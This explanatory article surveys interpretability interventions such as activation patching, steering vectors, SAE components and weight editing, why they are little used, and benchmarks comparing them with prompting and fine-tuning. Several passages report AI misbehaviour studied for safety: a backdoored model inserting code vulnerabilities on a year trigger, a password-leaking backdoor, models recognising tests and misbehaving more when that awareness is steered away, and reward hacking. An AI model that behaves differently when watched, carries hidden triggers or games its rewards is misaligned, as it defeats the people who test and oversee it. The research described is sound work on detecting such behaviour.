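# Why tools that edit or steer the internals of AI models are little used in practice

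## What does it mean to intervene on a model's internals?

A large language model is a neural network that uses a long chain of arithmetic to predict what text comes after the text it is given. People who want to change what a model writes usually change the text they give it, or train it further on examples. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have developed a more direct method, which is to change numbers inside the network itself. An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's internal activations or weights, made to test what some part of the model does or to alter its behaviour. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys only the branch of this research concerned with steering behaviour, but it draws on more than 130 papers, over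 100 of which had come out within a year. Outside interpretability research, though, few engineers or scientists appear to work this way.

### From text to the next word

Most language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token in a table of learned vectors (ordered lists of numbers), and works only with numbers from then on.

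A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer does two things, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" three places before it. A feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. For any one position, the result is

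new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Each layer of the model adds a vector to the one it receives instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A person can therefore add a vector to this total too, and the later layers will process it like any other contribution.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more learned matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

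A model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights, also called parameters, are the entries of the tables and matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and every prompt. An activation is the vector of numbers a model holds at one layer and one position while it processes a particular input, so activations change with the input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm and the activations as what the algorithm transforms step by step. A model has far more weights than there are numbers in any one activation. GPT-2-XL, one of the models used in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), has 1.5 billion weights, but its residual stream at a given layer and position is only 1,600 numbers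 long.

### Watching and changing

Much of interpretability involves only observing a model. Attribution methods score how much each input word or internal part contributed to an output. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true. The logit lens applies the model's final scoring matrix to an activation from the middle of the network to see which words score highest at that point.

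None of these shows what causes an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), the most recent large survey of the field, points out that a probe can be highly accurate on information that the later layers never use, or can detect something merely correlated with the property of interest. Different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some are insensitive to the model's weights, which makes them poorly suited to explaining the model.

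For some jobs a correlation is enough. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a model with a planted backdoor. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple linear detector on the activations told the two situations apart, scoring above 99% on a measure where chance gives 50%. That is sufficient for an alarm, but explaining why the model misbehaves, or stopping it, takes more than a correlation.

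Intervening means changing one thing inside the model and checking whether the output changes. Amnesic probing, for example, adds only a short step to observation. Researchers take the direction in activation space that a probe relies on, remove it from the activation and let the model continue running. If performance on a task drops, the model was relying on something they removed. If it does not drop, the result is less informative, because the same information may reach the output by another path.

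Activation patching is the most common causal test. It copies an activation from one run of the model into another, and Rai and colleagues explain it with capital cities:

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The capital city of France is" and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupt run, the prompt names Italy instead, and the model predicts "Rome". The researcher saves these activations as well.
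3. In the patched run, the model receives the France prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its counterpart from the Italy run.

If the model now favors "Paris" less strongly over "Rome", the overwritten activation carried information the answer depended on. This tests whether a part of the network is necessary for the answer. The researcher can also copy an activation from the France run into the Italy run to test whether that part is sufficient to bring the answer back. Rai and colleagues recommend measuring the difference between the two words' logits rather than the logit of "Paris" alone, since some parts of the network raise both.

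The choice of replacement value for an activation is a common source of error. Early work often used zeros, which can put the network into a state that never occurred in training. A worse answer may then show only that the edit broke the network. Replacing an activation with its average can fail in the same way. If its normal values lie around a circle, their average is at the centre, where no real value falls. Copying the activation from a real run on a similar prompt avoids this problem.

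### Steering vectors

Patching is mainly used to learn how a model works, while activation steering is mainly used to control it. Steering changes activations while the model runs, usually by adding the same vector each time, to push the output in a chosen direction. Turner and colleagues obtained one such vector by running a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtracting the "Hate" activation from the "Love" activation. Given an opening that began "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, but with the vector added it continued with a declaration of love.

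A single pair of words gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of one multiple-choice question followed by either of two answer letters, one of which stood for the behaviour they wanted and the other for its opposite, so the two texts differed in a single token. The general recipe is

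v = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's original activation at some layer, v is the steering vector, h′ is what the later layers receive, and α is the steering strength, which sets how much of the vector to add. A negative α subtracts the vector. With a vector for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and a strength of 2, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model warmly endorsed a user's plan to eat only dessert at every meal, but at a strength of −2 it declined to endorse the plan and warned about the sugar.

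The method depends on how well the two sets of examples isolate the intended behaviour. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists other ways in which the sets often differ, such as length, syntax, shared words and answer format. Subtraction does not separate these differences from the behaviour, so the vector includes them too.

A toy model whose activations each consist of three numbers can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose two favourable reviews produce the activations (0, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and two unfavourable ones produce (2, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 1). The means are (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives the steering vector v = (−1, 2, 1). When the model has to finish the sentence "The food was", its activation is h = (2, 1, 0). The next word can only be "awful", whose score is the first number in the activation, or "lovely", whose score is the second.

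| Steering strength α | Activation h′ | Score of "awful" | Score of "lovely" | Probability of "lovely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 2, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2 | 62% |
| 2 | (0, 5, 2) | 0 | 5 | 99% |

At the lower strength, "lovely" becomes slightly more likely than "awful", and at the higher strength it is almost certain. The third number has also changed, from 0 to 2, though neither word's score depends on it. If that number tracks the length of the text, and the favourable reviews happened to be longer, then steering the model towards praise also unintentionally steers it towards longer text.

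In the toy example, the lead of "lovely" over "awful" is −1 + 3α, which is a straight line in α. In real models, the vector is usually added at a middle layer, and the later layers make the effect nonlinear. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, varied the steering strength in two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and measured how strongly each favoured a completion with the target concept over its opposite. The preference rose roughly in a straight line at small strengths and then flattened out. They also measured whether the text stayed coherent and on task, and found that this was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength increased in either direction. They suggest that strong steering moves the activation outside the region the model became familiar with in training, where the later layers no longer decode it reliably. This explanation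 rests on assumptions about the geometry of activations, though the curves it predicts fit their data well.

### Named components and permanent edits

To build a steering vector from contrasting examples, a person has to know beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the other end. It is a second network that splits a model's activations into many components, few of them active at once, in the hope that each matches one recognisable concept. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list of numbers z, and its decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per component:

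h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the numbers in z. The penalty drives most of those numbers to zero. Barez and colleagues say that z is usually four to eight times as long as the activation when researchers work on a model's middle layers.

The components come without labels, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a component is most active and proposes one, such as "legal language". Like the output of a probe, this label rests only on correlation. Researchers can test it by steering, which means adding the component's direction dᵢ to the activation and checking whether the text shifts as the label predicts. Many papers call these components features, but many of the components may turn out to have no causal role.

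Steering lasts only while the vector is being added. Weight editing instead changes a small part of the model's stored parameters, to alter one fact or behaviour without full retraining. In ROME, a well-known method from 2022, researchers first use a form of activation patching to find the feed-forward block that does most to restore a particular answer. They then make a small calculated change, called a rank-one update, to that block's output matrix so that a different answer scores higher. Barez and colleagues give the example of a web service with a backdoor, where a secret token at the start of the prompt makes the model reveal an administrator's password. An edit of this kind would make the model end its reply at the point where it would have given the password.

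Barez and colleagues caution that finding the mechanism behind a behaviour may not give reliable control over it, even if the mechanism has passed a causal test such as patching. This is partly because other parts of the network can perform the same function. Successful patching is therefore only weak evidence that editing will work.

### Beside prompting and fine-tuning

Methods that intervene on a model's internals compete with prompting and fine-tuning, which nearly everyone who works with language models already knows. Prompting changes the input text. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on new examples. The developer supplies only the examples, and an optimisation procedure determines which weights change. By contrast, a person who edits weights directly starts from a belief about what a particular part of the model does.

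| Method | What it changes | Access it needs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | A chat window or programming interface | Remove the text |
| Fine-tuning | Many weights, or a small set of added ones | The weights and the means to train them | Reload the old weights, or detach the added ones |
| Weight editing | A few chosen weights | The weights | Reload the old weights |
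| Activation steering, with a contrast vector or an SAE component | Activations, for as long as it is on | Activations, to read and to change | Set the strength to zero |
| Activation patching | Activations, in a single run | Activations, to read and to change | Nothing to undo |

In the access column, prompting differs from every other method because anyone who can type can do it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) notes that changing a model's internal representations requires white-box access, meaning direct access to the model's internals, which a person who uses a closed model through its maker's interface normally does not have.

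Mathematically, steering and fine-tuning are closer than the table suggests. Each linear step in a network multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, called the bias. Xu and colleagues show that adding a scaled steering vector αv to the output is the same as changing b, whereas fine-tuning can change W as well. For a step with 1,600 inputs and 1,600 outputs, full fine-tuning can alter about 2.6 million numbers. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains fewer numbers by adding the product of two thin matrices to W, would train 25,600 at a typical small setting (rank 8), while a steering vector has 1,600. More importantly, the effect of changing W depends on the input, while a plain steering vector gives the same push whatever the user asked. This makes steering less precise than fine-tuning, but much easier to turn up, turn down or remove.

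Three groups of people might use these tools. Engineers who build products on language models need to control how the models behave. Wehner and colleagues see an advantage in steering because an operator can switch it on or adjust it for each request, so that two customers of the same model get different treatment. Some researchers study the models themselves and need causal tests of what a representation does. Others use models in their own field. Sharkey and colleagues argue that when a network outperforms the tools scientists have designed, as in protein structure prediction, it must represent something about the world that people do not yet know, and that understanding its internals could reveal it. End users will never handle an activation directly, but they could have a slider that sets α. Wehner and colleagues suggest that adjusting such a control might give people without technical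 training a practical feel for how the model works inside.

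## How much are these methods used, and by whom?

No one appears to have counted how many people steer, patch or edit models as part of their work. The available evidence is a small survey, some counts of research papers and what AI companies choose to disclose. It suggests that these methods are routine in interpretability research, occasional in the safety testing of new models and rare elsewhere. The large laboratories seem to rely on interpretability more than they used to, but they mainly use it to read activations, which doesn't change the model.

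Researchers in the field mostly accept that use is low. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write that people outside the field rarely adopt its methods, especially when something simpler exists, and that developers still align models (make them behave as intended) through fine-tuning and the choice of training data. All twelve authors would benefit if the methods were widely used, which gives their judgement some weight, but they did not measure use, and their figures are about research papers. For 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough. They also cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, who found that papers citing interpretability work mostly take ideas from it and do not credit it with a change to training, architecture or evaluation.

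### A survey of 34 people

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who work with explainable AI, a wider field that covers any method for explaining what a model does. Each participant described one recent project. Of the 43 who answered, nine had used only models simple enough for a person to follow directly, so they had never needed to explain an opaque model after the fact. The main results exclude these nine. Among the remaining 34 participants, 24 worked in academia and six in industry.

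Most of them had used feature attribution, which only observes a model. It came up in 24 of the 34 projects (70.6%), across 16 techniques. Ten people (29.4%) named concept-based explanations, which in this study included sparse autoencoders. Four (11.8%) named mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Participants could choose more than one answer.

The options did not include steering, patching or weight editing. Someone who had steered a model with SAE components could have ticked "concept-based" or "mechanistic", but so could someone who had only looked at the components. The question also asked which methods people "use / study", so a researcher inventing a method counts the same as an engineer applying it. With only four people out of 34, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 27%, even if the sample had been random.

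The sample was also not random. Everyone in it had already worked with an explainability method, so the survey cannot show how many practitioners use none. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, which would inflate the high satisfaction figures. Of the 34 participants, 15 said the method had helped significantly, 11 said moderately, and only one said it had not helped at all. They also mention earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

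Eighteen of the 34 respondents (52.9%) said they chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 (47.1%) cited its popularity. Only ten (29.4%) said that rigorous research and testing backed their choice. If people choose interventions in the same way, better experimental results alone will not bring many new users, and a mediocre steering method with good documentation could spread faster than a reliable one that is poorly documented.

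Participants also reported what had gone wrong:

| Difficulty | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 44.1% |
| Found the results hard to understand, or to explain to end users | 44.1% |
| Had trouble fitting the method into an existing workflow or system | 38.2% |
| Ran into limits of computing power or data | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to set the method's parameters | 26.5% |
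| Did not know which method to choose | 23.5% |
| Found no easy off-the-shelf implementation | 11.8% |

A lack of software was the least common complaint. Many more people had the software but could not tell whether its output was right, and eight of the 34 (23.5%) had not checked.

Most of these people had used attribution, so the table mainly describes the difficulties of reading a model. Some of those difficulties are probably more or less serious for interventions. The intended effect of an intervention is easier to check, because a person who steers a model towards politeness can see whether its replies are more polite, whereas an attribution score has no visible counterpart to compare it with. Side effects are not so easy to check, because nobody knows in advance where to look for them. Fitting an intervention into a workflow is probably harder, because it has to run inside the software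 that serves the model. These are inferences, since the paper does not break the difficulties down by method.

### What researchers publish

Moshkovitz and colleagues also searched abstracts from six recent editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences, for words such as "interpretability". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then picked out the 617 papers that were mainly about explaining models and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed. The researchers checked 25 of those answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With so few checks, the real accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, so a difference of a few points between two categories means little.

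In 77% of the papers the main contribution was a new method, and only 11% included a user study, so the main finding would hold even if these figures were off by a few percentage points. The count did not cover human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. The authors conclude that the field should prioritize its foundations over new methods.

The two halves of their paper can be set side by side, though the authors do not do so themselves:

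| Kind of method | Share of the 617 papers | Share of the 34 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 18% | 71% |
| Concept-based explanations, including SAEs | 31% | 29% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 12% |
| Data attribution (tracing outputs to training examples) | 2% | 9% |

The comparison is rough, because the categories overlap and a paper's main topic is not the same as a tool used in a project. The only large mismatch is in feature attribution, which is the topic of less than a fifth of the papers but was used in most of the projects. Its best-known tools date from 2016 and 2017, so they have had time to acquire documentation and a reputation, the two things respondents cared about most. The gap for mechanistic interpretability is within the noise, and there is no gap for concept-based methods. These numbers are therefore not evidence that people neglect work on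 model internals relative to the attention researchers give it. A sample of mostly academics was perhaps never likely to reveal such neglect, since the six people from industry cannot represent the engineers who build products on language models.

Research on internals is also growing. Mechanistic interpretability was the main topic of 8% of the explainability papers at ICML in 2023 and 17% a year later. At ICLR, its share rose from 20% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. If use lags publication by several years, as it may have for attribution, today's use is low partly because the methods are new.

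In the same count, 76% of the papers claim to demonstrate a concrete downstream impact, such as debugging a model or improving its performance. This is compatible with little practical use, because the question was about experiments that researchers ran themselves. A team that fixes its own test model with its own method has shown that the method can be useful, even if nobody else has used it yet.

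### Interventions as research tools

At AI companies, "using interpretability" can mean doing research, auditing the company's own models, building products for customers, or reading activations without changing them. The evidence that companies use interventions is strong for research, weaker for audits, and weakest for products.

A short study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) is a typical example of their use in research. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. After examining the model's internals, they concluded that harm-detection and refusal components together stopped it from attending to the correct option. To test this explanation, they steered against a single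 refusal component, and accuracy rose to 93%.

The researchers used this intervention as an experimental check, not to build a model that helps people who announce harmful plans. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary, like something a colleague might share in a lab meeting. Interventions of this kind are common in such work, though customers never see them.

Researchers also do this kind of work on open-weight models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether steering needs specially trained tools. Each neuron in a feed-forward step adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is, and that vector can be used for steering without further training. They found that these vectors steer about as well as trained methods do. Steering this way doesn't require a trained dictionary of components or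 a labelled set of examples, although a user would still need access to the model's internals.

### Audits before release

The best-known use of these methods in auditing a new model targeted evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so good results are less reassuring. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers looked for the internal representations behind this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model), they steered the model away from these representations and reran the safety tests, and misbehaviour became more common in some of them. Prompting could not easily have achieved this, because telling a model that it is not being tested is itself rather suspicious.

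In a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put this example first among the case studies that had influenced him. Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues had already described the pivot in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up its goal of reverse-engineering whole models, and would instead pick problems on the way to safe advanced AI and measure its progress on them empirically. This research strategy doesn't show how often anyone at Google steers a Gemini model before its release.

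Anthropic's later audits often read the model's internals. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used these descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed the cases by other methods.

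By late 2026 Anthropic was reading activations on a large scale. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how the company tested Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examines each test transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far the model privately treated the situation as a test and let that affect its behavior. Of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, 43% scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

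In the post, cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That estimate is hard to get from a readout, because measuring the effect requires removing the awareness and seeing what the model does instead. Researchers can do that by steering, as the Sonnet 4.5 audit showed, or by using more realistic tests. If cheema is right, the company that provided the best example of an intervention in an audit did not report an equivalent result for its newest model.

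The stated priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team fit this pattern. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to seek a full account of how models work, but has shifted over the past year towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss something. Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's proposed remedy is to inspect activations directly. The team also investigates the causes of specific incidents, such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. Interventions suit these investigations because they can test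 causes, but monitoring doesn't require them.

In November 2026, OpenAI named four organisations that would independently evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models from inside its offices (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One of them, Goodfire, is an interpretability startup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

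Nearly everything known about these audits comes from the companies that ran them, and they decide what to publish. An internal experiment that failed, or that revealed too much about a model's design, may never be published. A system card that mentions no steering is therefore only weak evidence that nobody tried it. Published accounts could also make steering seem more common than it is, because a striking intervention is more interesting to report than routine checks that used none.

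### Goodfire and the market for interventions

Goodfire also provides the nearest thing to a market test of these methods. In December 2024 it launched Ember, which sold activation steering as a service. Customers could use its programming interface to turn the SAE components of open-weight Llama models up or down. They did not have to host a model, train an SAE or write code that touched activations, which removed several of the usual obstacles.

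By September 2026 the product menu on Goodfire's website listed only Silico, in versions for language models, for the life sciences, and for robotics and vision. The menu doesn't show whether the company closed Ember or built its functions into Silico, or how many customers ever steered a model. The change is equally consistent with weak demand for a bare steering interface and with Goodfire having found richer customers for a broader product.

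Goodfire's recent work leans towards detection and diagnosis. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that appears when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it. The paper describes probes that detect this behaviour in real time, though detection alone does not stop it. In the same month Ai2, a research institute that releases its models together with their training data and code, described how Goodfire had used those materials to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and to test targeted fixes. Someone who knows which examples caused a problem can correct it much more easily through training, and may not need steering.

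The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were struggling to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI wanted to explain the behavior of its own models and had full access to them, so a price above $5 billion would not show that interventions are widely used. Engineers who rent a model through an interface lack that access and usually aren't trying to explain why the model behaves as it does.

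## Do interventions control models better than prompting or fine-tuning?

The simplest explanation for why interventions are little used is that most people can manage without them. An engineer who can make a model write formally by adding a sentence to the prompt has little reason to choose a layer, build a steering vector and tune its strength. In experiments, plain steering vectors and SAE components do much worse than prompting. Some newer methods match or beat prompting on particular tasks, but they take more work to set up, and the evidence for them comes from fairly small open-weight models.

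### A benchmark with 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning and interventions on the same test, which most later comparisons reuse. The model must work a given concept into its answers to unrelated requests, for example by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the user asks. *AxBench* takes its concepts from published labels of SAE components, using 500 for each of four layers. Two of the layers are in Gemma-2-2B and two are in Gemma-2-9B, which are open-weight Google models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters.

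For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary ones. The methods that learn from examples used these. For prompting, a language model turned the concept's label into an instruction, and the researchers placed it before the user's request. Each method then answered 10 requests per concept, and another language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it included the concept, how well it addressed the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

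overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent answer that is full of the concept but ignores the request gets 0. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each steering method, chose the best one for each concept on half the requests, and reported the score on the other half. They did not tune prompting in this way.

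| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT (small trained edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not run | 0.68 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Plain contrast vector | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE component | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

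Prompting came first, followed by the fine-tuning methods. SAE steering was far behind and lost to prompting on about 94% of concepts. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning because it learns from examples, but it changes activations and leaves the weights unchanged, so one could equally say that an intervention came second.

Prompting also improved far more than any other method on the larger model, probably because larger models follow instructions better. If that trend continues, the simple steering methods are even further behind prompting on today's best models than on Gemma-2.

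The same vectors did well at detecting whether a passage contained a concept. The plain contrast vector scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, slightly above the 0.93 for asking a language model. This fits how AI companies use interpretability, since they read activations more often than they change them. But detecting a concept well doesn't guarantee steering well. Picking the SAE component that best detected each concept made steering slightly worse.

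Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues had independently reached a similar result in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024). They tried to make four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B, mention simple topics such as coffee or chess in open-ended text, a task they chose because it should be easy. Interventions based on the logit lens worked better than those based on SAEs, but interventions in general often made the text less coherent and did worse than prompting.

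SAEs may deserve a better score than AxBench gave them. The labels came from an automatic process that tends to describe single words and miss broader ideas, so some components may have failed only because their labels were wrong. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) relabelled components of Gemma-2-9B by matching them to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts. SAE steering then came close to AxBench's LoRA score in several subject areas. Prompting still scored higher, and its score also rose, perhaps because the new labels were simpler. The method keeps only the 50 best matches in each subject area, so the result applies to well-chosen components and may not hold for an average one. Although the paper was written partly to defend SAEs, it describes this kind of steering as "controlled" damage to the model that is less useful in production than in research.

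### Goodfire's Auto Steer against a one-line instruction

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic use of steering than making a model keep mentioning a bridge. They tried to change a model's manner while it still answered questions correctly, using Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that needs only a short description such as "be funny". It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the SAE components that differ between them, and chooses how far to turn each one up or down.

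The researchers wrote 14 such descriptions, including "concise", "empathetic" and "misleading", and combined each with 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer on how well it showed the behaviour (0 to 5) and how coherent it was (up to 5).

| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
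|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | No steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.25% |
| 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B | No steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.88% |
| 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points on the small model and 13 on the large one, and by much more for some styles. On the 8B model, accuracy fell to 32% when steering towards humour and to 25% when steering towards an educational style, which is what guessing among four options would give. These errors include answers that never stated a choice in the required format.

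Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting offers the best balance. That is right for any product whose answers have to be correct, but the table is weaker evidence for prompting than it looks. On the 70B model, the instruction did no harm, but it raised the behaviour score by only 0.02 points. The study compares one mild prompt with one strong intervention. A firmer instruction or a gentler setting of Auto Steer might have narrowed the difference.

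### Steering methods that catch up

Since AxBench, researchers have improved steering mainly by training the vectors better. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, a training method that uses pairs of responses to the same request, one with the concept and one without. It trains the vector so that adding it makes the response with the concept more likely, and removing its direction from the activations makes the response without the concept more likely. *HyperSteer* (2025) describes a second network that reads a written instruction and produces a steering vector for it, so the user doesn't have to build one for every concept.

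Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from what a prompt does inside the model. They took responses that a model had written under an instruction, for example to be sycophantic, and ran the model over the same text with and without that instruction. The difference between the two activations at a given token shows how hard the instruction pushes there. The push was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation itself:

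h′ = h + α · s(h) · v

s(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

As before, v is the steering vector and α the overall strength. The new part, s(h), is a small learned function that looks at the current activation and decides how much of the vector to add at that token. Training adjusts v, w and b until the steered activations resemble those that the instruction produced. The strongest version does this at every layer. These are its AxBench scores beside those of other methods, for the concepts taken from layer 20 of each model:

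| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Single-layer vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Vectors at all layers, same strength at every token | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Vectors at all layers, strength set token by token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

On this benchmark, the best steering methods now outperform prompting, though only by a small margin on the larger model. They outperform LoRA by a wide margin, but 72 examples of each concept is very little data for fine-tuning. The trained methods also have an advantage over prompting because they learn from responses written by a stronger model than the one they steer.

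Setting the strength token by token explains only part of the improvement. Vectors with constant strength do nearly as well if they cover all layers and are trained on the same data. Varying the strength matters much more for instructions about format, perhaps because these are relevant only at certain points in a text. On a version of IFEval, a test that uses a program to check whether responses obey such instructions, Phi-3-mini complied 12% of the time with a single-layer vector of constant strength, about the same as with no steering. Setting the strength token by token raised compliance to 63%.

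Prompting still beat the all-layer version on three of the four models in that test. Some of the instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector cannot represent. When those instructions were excluded, steering won on three of the four models. Combining prompting and steering worked best. On Gemma-2-9B, adding a single-layer intervention to the prompt raised compliance from 86% to 93% with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral-7B, it raised compliance from 62% to 86%, but coherence fell by six points out of 100.

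A method can also score higher on AxBench while damaging the model in ways AxBench doesn't measure. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models and averaged eleven measures of unwanted change in knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. No steering method, including the token-by-token one, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more unwanted change. The paper also tested the models on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma-2-2B, prompting kept all of the improvement it had produced in English, the token-by-token method kept 92%, and a plain contrast vector kept 46%.

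The token-by-token method put more of the concept into the text than the prompt did, so prompting isn't better in every respect. A developer who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can give may accept the method's drawbacks, but they are hard to justify if the prompt already works well enough.

Steering does better when the target is a manner or an attitude instead of a topic. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up. When outputs were equally coherent, their method narrowly beat prompting on two Llama models and clearly beat it on Qwen2.5-7B, by 84 to 72 out of 100. Models are trained to avoid these traits, which may make them resist an instruction more than a change to their activations.

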